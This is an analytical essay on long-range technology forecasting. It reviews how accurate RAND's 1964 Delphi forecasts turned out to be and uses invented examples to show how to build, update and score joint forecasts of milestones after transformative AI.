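Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires separately and anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to the most eloquent or senior person, or defending an opinion because they have stated it in public.

Gordon and Helmer ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel had four rounds about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people answered each round.

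The science panel worked as follows:

1. Members proposed inventions that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the proposals into 49 items.
2. For each item, members divided 100% of probability among several periods, the last of which included "never". Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance, and took the median and quartiles of those years.
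3. The panel saw where it broadly agreed, and anyone who strongly disagreed gave reasons. Members also made new estimates for 17 of the disputed items, some of which Gordon and Helmer had reworded.
4. Members saw the majority view beside the minority's reasons and gave their final estimates.

The quartiles show how far the experts differed from one another. They don't show how unsure any one expert was.

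Opinions converged, and for a typical repeated question the final range between the quartiles was five eighths as wide as the original. But the median answer could also shift by decades. The median date for widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had clarified the question and the panel's membership had changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the shift came from better arguments.

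Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, attributed convergence among Delphi panelists to group suggestion rather than genuine consensus. Dalkey and Brown, in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, reported that RAND's experiments had shown distinct advantages in systematic methods like Delphi. Both may be right, since a group can pool what its members know about almanac facts or next year's events but may have little knowledge to pool about technology thirty years ahead.

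Later users have often simplified the method. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), many ask experts only for the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and don't ask them to explain extreme answers in writing. Current surveys of AI researchers mostly leave out the feedback too.

### Ten dates and what happened

The table gives ten of the final forecasts. The outcomes are rough judgements, because many of the items have no precise test.

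| Milestone | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Achieved in 1969 |
| Simple, inexpensive contraception | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Roughly on time |
| Widespread automatic decisions in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Common for narrow business decisions only |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not achieved |
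| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Rocket fuel made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Correction of some inherited defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear successes around 2000 |
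| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |

A median date is only an even bet, so several misses would be no disgrace. But Gordon and Helmer also asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which they were 90% confident of each event. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for even odds. For fusion power, this rule gives

1964 + 1.8 × (1986 − 1964) ≈ 2004.

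The same rule gives 2011 for the IQ tests, weather control and lunar fuel, and 2018 for general immunisation. All five milestones missed these dates. The 90% dates have passed for eight of the ten milestones in the table, and at least five of those eight missed them. A well-calibrated panel would expect about one miss. The ten are not a random sample, but the choice of examples is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

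The forecast about IQ tests shows how agreement can make a forecast worse. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of its members answered "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round, they specified that "understand" meant answering printed questions, and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. The panel had become more confident but had moved away from the decade when language models could first read and answer such tests.

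Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' answers predicted a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. The space specialists seem to have assumed that governments would keep funding space programmes as they did in 1964. When the United States cut its spending after the Moon landings, nearly every later date on the list became too early. These errors were in effect one mistake about budgets, so counting them separately would exaggerate how much they tell us about the experts' engineering judgement.

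### What counts as a correct forecast?

Published assessments differ in how strictly they grade forecasts. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) is an informal RAND retrospective with no scoring rule. It credits the experts with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation, among others. It counts as misses their predictions of control over gravity and ageing, and their forecast that the world population would be 8 billion around 2100. The population was already close to 8 billion in 2020.

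In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts from a range of scientific fields rate each one on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45% to have come true, according to Coefficient Giving's review of the assessment.

It is hard to know whether 45% is a good score. Open Philanthropy (2017), an earlier copy of the same review, notes that there is no baseline to compare it with, that much of the wording is ambiguous, and that Kahn and Wiener may not have intended every item as a forecast. A score of 45% would be poor if most of the innovations were already in development in 1967, but impressive if most had seemed unlikely.

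Other reviews find the same optimism. The economist John Kay writes that Kahn's Hudson Institute assumed that the 1960s pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would continue, and so expected far more change than occurred. For *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

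Opinions about individual futurists are more divided. Holden Karnofsky, looking mainly at the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, concluded in 2022 that the record seemed fine. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* is also favorable, concluding that the future of technology was relatively easy to foresee, though human nature was not. The programmer Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists in 2022 and found that most of them were usually wrong.

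They were looking at different people, but the scores also depend heavily on how a grader treats predictions that came true late or only in part. A strict grader, who wanted the thing described at about the stated time, would pass three of the ten RAND forecasts in the table. A lenient grader might also pass automatic decisions and the IQ tests, for a total of five. Lenient grading is reasonable for judging whether futurists can imagine what is possible, but the strict score is better for anyone who wants to use the dates.

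### The same milestones, forty years later

In 2005 Ian Neild and Ian Pearson compiled a technology timeline for British Telecom (BT). Elon University's *Forward 150* lists some of the developments it placed between 2026 and 2045. Several resemble items in the RAND study:

| Milestone | RAND, 1964 | BT, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Moon base | by 1984 | 2026–2045 |
| Control of rain or regional weather | 1990 | 2026–2045 |
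| Machines as clever as very clever people, or cleverer | 1990 | 2026–2045 |
| Direct links between brains and computers | 2010 or 2020 | 2026–2045 |

The definitions vary. For example, BT's Moon base is the size of a small village, and its clever machines are robots superior to humans in both body and mind. Still, forecasters put most of these milestones 20 to 26 years away in 1964 and 21 to 40 years away in 2005, so the predicted wait had not shortened after four decades of research.

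The predicted dates in this part of BT's timeline are only now arriving, so most of its items can't count as failures until 2045. Some items predicted things that already existed, unless BT meant something more ambitious. Doctors were already treating patients with electronic brain implants in the 1990s, and people had been seeding clouds to make rain since the 1940s.

Forecasters can grade a forecast before its date arrives. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) describes a team that reviewed 107 of its forecasts for 2025 about 15 years after making them. The team rated each on a five-point scale, whose first two ratings were "already happening" and "coming soon", meaning closer to the present than to 2025. Forecasters of what follows transformative AI could do the same.

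### Old records and faster research

RAND's and BT's forecasters were predicting the arrival of technologies that people would have to invent at roughly the usual pace. If AI takes over research, forecasts could be off by many fewer calendar years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, a forecaster who thought a technology needed 50 years of ordinary research when it needed 100 would be wrong by less than a year and a half.

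That holds only for work that speeds up. If a treatment needs three long trials in a row and the forecaster allowed for one, the error stays just as large. Forecasts of Moon bases would also have been wrong with faster research, mainly because governments stopped wanting to pay for the bases. Automated industry might make a base cheap enough for someone to build anyway, but a forecaster still has to say who would build it.

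Moving every date later to correct for past optimism would also be a mistake. RAND's experts expected clever machines decades too soon, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts recently underestimated how fast AI was improving at software tasks. The old forecasts are a better reason for caution about fusion, vaccines and space travel than about AI itself.

The acceleration expected after transformative AI is a long-range forecast, and earlier forecasts like it have failed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society often disagree more about how technology has changed through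 history than about AI itself.

Applying RAND's record to the 2030s seems to assume that AI will leave the pace of research much as it was, which is the point in dispute. Adams's failure is a reason not to extend one curve to everything else, but it seems to count less against forecasters who explain how AI would speed up research and measure whether it has begun to do so.

### Why separate dates were not enough

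Gordon and Helmer already saw that their panels' answers depended on one another. A minority of the population panel predicted famine. The science panel expected factories to make synthetic protein within about 40 years and large-scale ocean farming to follow, which ought to prevent famine. But the automation panel didn't expect an effective worldwide system for distributing such abundance until well into the twenty-first century, so people might starve even if the world had enough food. No panel was asked to consider all three forecasts together.

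Some dates also depended on policy. The weapons panel estimated when each weapon would be ready under existing plans and under a crash programme. It expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. When members had to give a single date and guess whether a crash programme would happen, their answers became about 30% less precise. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that standard, the two conditional dates were more useful than the single one because they separated doubts about engineering from doubts about policy.

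Comparing a panel's medians can mislead, because the two medians may come from different people. The war panel's median probability of a major war within ten years fell by 75% if governments adopted the measures each member favoured, but the median reduction in members' own estimates was only 25%. The same problem can arise when someone subtracts one median date from another.

In 1968 Gordon and Hayward published cross-impact analysis, a method for dealing with such links. They noted that a list of separate forecasts can contain events that reinforce each other or rule each other out. Their method uses a matrix with a row and a column for every event. Each cell records whether one event would make another more or less likely, how strongly, and after what delay. A computer picks an event, decides at random whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and moves on to the next.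 Repeating this process many times gives a revised probability for every event.

Two events are enough to show what the matrix adds. Suppose experts give cheap rockets (A) a 40% chance within 20 years and a lunar base (B) a 30% chance, and say that cheap rockets would raise the chance of a base to 60% (all invented figures). These numbers determine the chance of a base without cheap rockets, because

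P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A),

0.30 = 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × P(B if not A),

which gives P(B if not A) = 0.10. The chance of getting both is 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%, twice the 12% that someone would get by treating the events as independent. The chance of getting neither is 54% instead of 42%.

The matrix can also expose contradictions. If the experts had said that cheap rockets would raise the chance of a base to 90%, the chance of both would be 36%, which is impossible if the overall chance of a base is only 30%. They would have to change at least one of their answers.

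Someone who learned only that a base existed should double their estimate of the chance of cheap rockets, to 0.24/0.30 = 80%. That increase is mostly because a base is a sign that cheap rockets came first, so it shouldn't be entered in the matrix as the effect of a base on rockets. Experts who fill in a matrix have to know whether a cell is for a causal effect or for how much one event is evidence of another, because mixing the two would count the same link twice.

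The number of cells also grows quickly as milestones are added. RAND's charts for science, automation, space and weapons list 136 milestones, counting a few twice, so a complete matrix would need 136 × 135 = 18,360 judgements, more than any panel could consider carefully. A forecaster has to choose a short list of milestones or find a few common causes, such as the pace of research or the size of the space budget, that explain most of the links.

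## Joining the milestones into one forecast

Even with a short list of milestones, a forecaster has to decide how the dates depend on one another. Asking people for each date separately doesn't reveal this. In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine learning researchers who expected human-level AI early showed no significant tendency to expect other AI milestones early. The milestones could still be related, because a correlation across people only shows whether some are more optimistic than others in general. A joint forecast requires knowing how far one person would move the later dates if the first milestone came early.

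### What the forecast has to state

A joint forecast of what follows transformative AI needs at least these parts:

- A starting event that people will recognise when it happens. "After AGI" won't do while people disagree about whether AGI already exists.
- A test for each milestone, which also settles whether the date refers to first existence, wide use or a measurable effect on society.
- The prerequisites of each milestone. If it needs several things, the wait begins when the last of them arrives. If any one of several routes is enough, the first route to succeed sets the date.
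- A distribution for each gap, counted from when the prerequisites are in place.
- Causes that would speed up or delay several steps at once, such as better robots or a war.
- Feedback from the economy and from policy. Profits from early automation can pay for more factories, and alarm at rapid progress can lead governments to stop it.
- The probability that each milestone never happens.
- Rules, written in advance, for revising the forecast and for scoring it.

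Sarma and colleagues recommend organising forecasts around conditional questions, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would change those odds. They also point out that a forecast can affect what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving and became a target that chipmakers planned around. A widely believed forecast of rapid change after AI might attract investment or provoke a ban.

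### Three milestones in two possible worlds

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Let A be AI that matches top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, B be industry that can double its own capacity without human labour, and C be molecular manufacturing of the kind Drexler proposed. A real forecast would need stricter tests for whether each milestone has been reached.

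Suppose there is a 40% chance that progress is fast, in which case milestone B follows milestone A by 2 years and milestone C follows B by 3. Otherwise progress is slow, and the gaps are 10 and 20 years. C then arrives either 5 or 30 years after A, so the chance that it arrives within 10 years of A is 40%.

A forecaster who treated the gaps as independent would instead put the chance that both are short at 16% (0.4 × 0.4), because each gap has a 40% chance of being short.

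| Years from A to C | Gaps with a shared cause | Independent gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 16% |
| 13 | 0% | 24% |
| 22 | 0% | 24% |
| 30 | 60% | 36% |

The two forecasts give the same probabilities for each gap taken alone and the same average wait of 20 years for C. But assuming the gaps are independent moves probability from the extremes to the middle, so C looks less likely within 10 years and more likely within 25 (64% instead of 40%). A government that relied on the independent forecast would underprepare for the fast world and might also expect benefits in the 2050s that wouldn't arrive in the slow world.

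To turn these waits into calendar years, the forecaster also needs a distribution for A and a view on whether an early A makes the fast world more likely. Suppose A is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040. C can then arrive by 2040 only if A comes early and the world is fast. If the fast world has a 40% chance whenever A arrives, the chance of C by 2040 is 20%. If the fast world has a 60% chance after an early A and 20% after a late one, the chance of C by 2040 rises to 30%. Kokotajlo argues that a late start could bring a faster takeoff, and reversing the two percentages to reflect this gives 10%. The chance of C by 2040 therefore varies threefold with the assumed link between A's date and the speed of what follows, which most published forecasts don't specify.

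### A halt, and a way around it

Now suppose that in the fast world there is a 25% chance that governments react to A by banning automated factories for 15 years. In the slow world, they see no need for a ban. If there is a ban, B arrives 17 years after A and C arrives 20 years after A, so the chance of C within ten years falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%.

C might also be reachable without B, for example through the tiny, partly biological machines that Cotra considers. Suppose the ban doesn't cover laboratories, and ordinary laboratories could develop these machines eight years after A, with a 30% chance of success in the fast world and 5% in the slow one. C arrives by whichever route finishes first.

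| World | Ban on factories | Laboratory route | Years to B | Years to C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | No | Makes no difference | 2 | 5 | 30% |
| Fast | Yes | Works | 17 | 8 | 3% |
| Fast | Yes | Fails | 17 | 20 | 7% |
| Slow | No | Works | 10 | 8 | 3% |
| Slow | No | Fails | 10 | 30 | 57% |

The three rows in which C arrives within ten years add up to 36% (30% + 3% + 3%). There is also a 6% chance that C comes before B, which was impossible when C depended on B. If the ban also covered laboratories, the second row would no longer count towards the ten-year total, which would fall to 33%, so having two routes protects less against delay when the same policy can block both.

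The forecast so far assumes that C eventually arrives. If there is instead a 20% chance, the same in every world, that C is impossible to build, the chance of C within ten years becomes 0.8 × 0.36 ≈ 29%. Ten years without C would raise the chance that it is impossible only from 20% to 0.20/(1 − 0.288) ≈ 28%, because being in the slow world would be the more likely reason for the delay.

### Trees, networks and simulations

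The five rows above form an event tree. A forecaster starts from A, splits the future at each uncertain event, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier events on that path have happened. A small tree is easy to check and shows the order of events clearly. But ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 paths, and a tree has to reduce continuous waiting times to a few possible dates.

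A Bayesian network has an arrow for each direct influence and, for each event, a table of its probabilities given the events that directly influence it. Here, arrows would run from the speed of the world to the ban, the laboratory route and both gaps. Specifying every combination of ten yes-or-no events takes 1,023 probabilities, but if at most two others directly influence each event, a network needs no more than 40. Unlike a cross-impact matrix, it doesn't require an estimate for every pair of events. A forecaster can also use it to reason backwards, inferring the likely speed of the world if B happens early.

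The saving depends on knowing which arrows to leave out. A missing arrow means that one event doesn't directly affect another, and forecasters can easily imply this by accident when they forget a link. Standard networks also can't contain loops. If investment pays for robots and the robots' profits pay for more investment, the forecaster has to use separate entries for each year.

Simulation handles such feedback more naturally, and it allows any wait instead of two or three. Let the gaps be

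G₁ = 5 × e^(X₁) and G₂ = 10 × e^(X₂),

where X₁ and X₂ each follow a standard normal distribution. The median gaps are then 5 and 10 years. If every run draws X₁ and X₂ separately, C arrives within ten years of A in about 22% of runs. If each run uses one draw for both, because a single cause sets the pace of everything, the figure is about 34%. The difference is smaller than in the example with two worlds, but still large enough to matter.

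The AI Futures Project's model shares its parameters across milestones. In METR's simpler model, Thomas Kwa drew the basic parameters independently. The dates within a run are still related, because they all follow from the same draw. But drawing the parameters independently leaves out any link between the causes themselves, such as a recession that slows the growth of both chips and research staff.

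With simulation, readers can't easily see which assumption produced the answer. Extra runs reduce random error but don't correct a wrong equation. With 40 runs, the number METR plots, an estimate of a 40% chance would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, it would be about half a point. For three or four milestones, a tree is probably the best place to start, because other people can argue with it. Simulation becomes worth the trouble once feedback and exact timing matter.

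### Which early observations should move the later dates

An observation is useful if it is much more likely in one world than in the other. Suppose forecasters track robot production in the two years before A, and production has an 80% chance of growing rapidly if the world is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. In the version where C is always possible, seeing rapid growth would raise the chance of C within ten years of A from 36% to 61%, and not seeing it would lower that chance to 16%.

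The timing of B is even more informative. If B comes within three years of A, the world must be fast, and C will arrive within ten years of A. If B takes longer, the chance of C within ten years of A falls to about 9%. In the forecast with independent gaps, an early B would bring C closer by shortening the wait from A to B, but it wouldn't change the expected wait from B to C.

The forecaster also has to ask *why* B is late. If governments have banned the factories, the world is fast, and C has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and is certain within twenty. If there is no ban, the world is slow, and the chance of C is 5% by either date. A lack of factories can therefore mean that C is close or far away, depending on the cause. The certainty comes from using only two worlds, but the point holds whenever policy responds to speed.

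The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find informative early questions for a different long-range forecast, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast. McCaslin and colleagues combined the two estimates into each question's value of information, which is large only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

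Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, but even the best scored only about 6% of the highest possible value. The comparison is also uncertain because only eight people rated the questions, and the method took a lot of work. Nobody yet knows whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs four of the questions with the extinction question, so more people can forecast them together.

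Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if AI completes weeks-long software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They warn against automatic triggers, because a threshold's meaning usually looks less clear once AI has crossed it. Either event would be a good reason to move A earlier. The gaps to B and C should change less, since progress in software is only indirect evidence about how long factories take to build or how many molecular experiments must be done in sequence.

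### Scoring a forecast that has only partly come due

Anyone grading a joint forecast in 2035 will find that some milestones have happened and others haven't. Grading only those that have happened favours forecasters who give early dates for everything.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products that lasted six months on average. After four months, about 21% had failed. Scoring only those failures ranked a forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early above one who had the same information and used it correctly.

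The solution is to cut off the forecast at the grading date as well. Everything the forecaster placed after that date, including "never", becomes a single probability of "not yet". One suitable rule is the logarithmic score, in which lower is better:

- −ln f(t) if the event happened at time t,
- −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it hasn't happened by the grading date τ.

Here f(t) is the forecast's probability density at time t, and F(t) is the probability it gives to the event happening by time t. For a forecast with only a few possible dates, the probability it gave to the date when the event happened replaces f(t).

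In the first version of the example, suppose one forecaster links the gaps and another treats them as independent. If B arrives after two years, both score −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, because both gave that a 40% chance. They stay tied until the fifth year, because neither expected C sooner than three years after B. If C then arrives, the first forecaster adds no penalty, because B's early arrival had made them certain C would come that year, and the second adds another 0.92. Scoring only the early milestones would not have shown which forecaster understood the dependence.

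If C doesn't arrive in the fifth year, the first forecaster's penalty becomes infinite. This is harsh but fair, because the forecaster gave no probability to a short first gap followed by a long second one. A real forecast should reserve some probability for possibilities that its model leaves out.

Forecasters can also be scored on summaries of their forecasts. Taggart and colleagues prove that medians and other percentiles can be scored fairly at a cut-off date, but means can't. Two forecasts can be identical up to 2035 and still have very different means because they make different predictions for 2100.

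For several milestones at once, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, adapt the energy score:

E‖Z − y‖ − ½ E‖Z − Z′‖.

Here y is the list of observed dates, and Z and Z′ are two lists drawn independently from the forecast, all cut off at the grading date. The first term penalises distance from what happened, and the second corrects for how spread out the forecast is. The score suits simulations because it needs only their runs, not a formula for the probabilities. It can test the links between milestones only over the observed period.

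The method also requires that the end of the observation period give no hidden information about the dates. Critics would break this rule if they graded a forecast as soon as it missed a milestone. Treating a ban in the example as an ordinary end to the observations would also break it, because bans happen only in the fast world.

Even under a fair scoring rule, a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If C has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, there is a 60% chance that it won't, in which case a forecaster who gave it 16% will score better than one who gave it 40%. There will be only one transition after A, and scoring more milestones adds less evidence than their number suggests if they all depend on the same causes. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would at least give each forecaster a track record. They accept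 that accuracy on short, clear questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

### Does a long chain just multiply guesses?

*Multiple stage fallacy* objects to this whole way of forecasting, arguing that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, since they are reluctant to give any one stage a probability close to 100%. Its example is Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. A 50% chance of passing each of the last two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

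Multiplying the stages was valid, but the probabilities for the later stages should have assumed that Trump had already done surprisingly well, which would have been evidence that the original view of his campaign was wrong. The 16% figure for C contains the same error. If the first gap is short, the chance that the second is short is 100%, not 40%, so the correct product is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. With five gaps, treating them as independent would give about 1% instead of 40%.

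*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing alternative routes makes a milestone look too likely. If ten routes to C were independent and each had a 10% chance of working, there would be a 65% chance that at least one works. But if all ten needed the same discovery and would certainly work once somebody made it, the chance would still be 10%.

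Asking for so many conditional probabilities is a real weakness, because people are bad at imagining how much an early surprise would change their minds. In the article on the fallacy, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends avoiding the method altogether. But someone who just answers "2045" for molecular manufacturing has still made guesses about when A arrives, whether C needs automated factories and what governments will do, perhaps without noticing. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that when one person writes down the structure of a forecast, others can put in their own probabilities or add a missing step.

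It makes sense for a forecaster to estimate C directly before building the tree, then compare the two results. If the direct estimate were 60% and the tree gave 36%, the tree might be missing a route to C, or the forecaster might have ignored the ban when making the direct estimate. Averaging the numbers straight away would hide which of these had happened.
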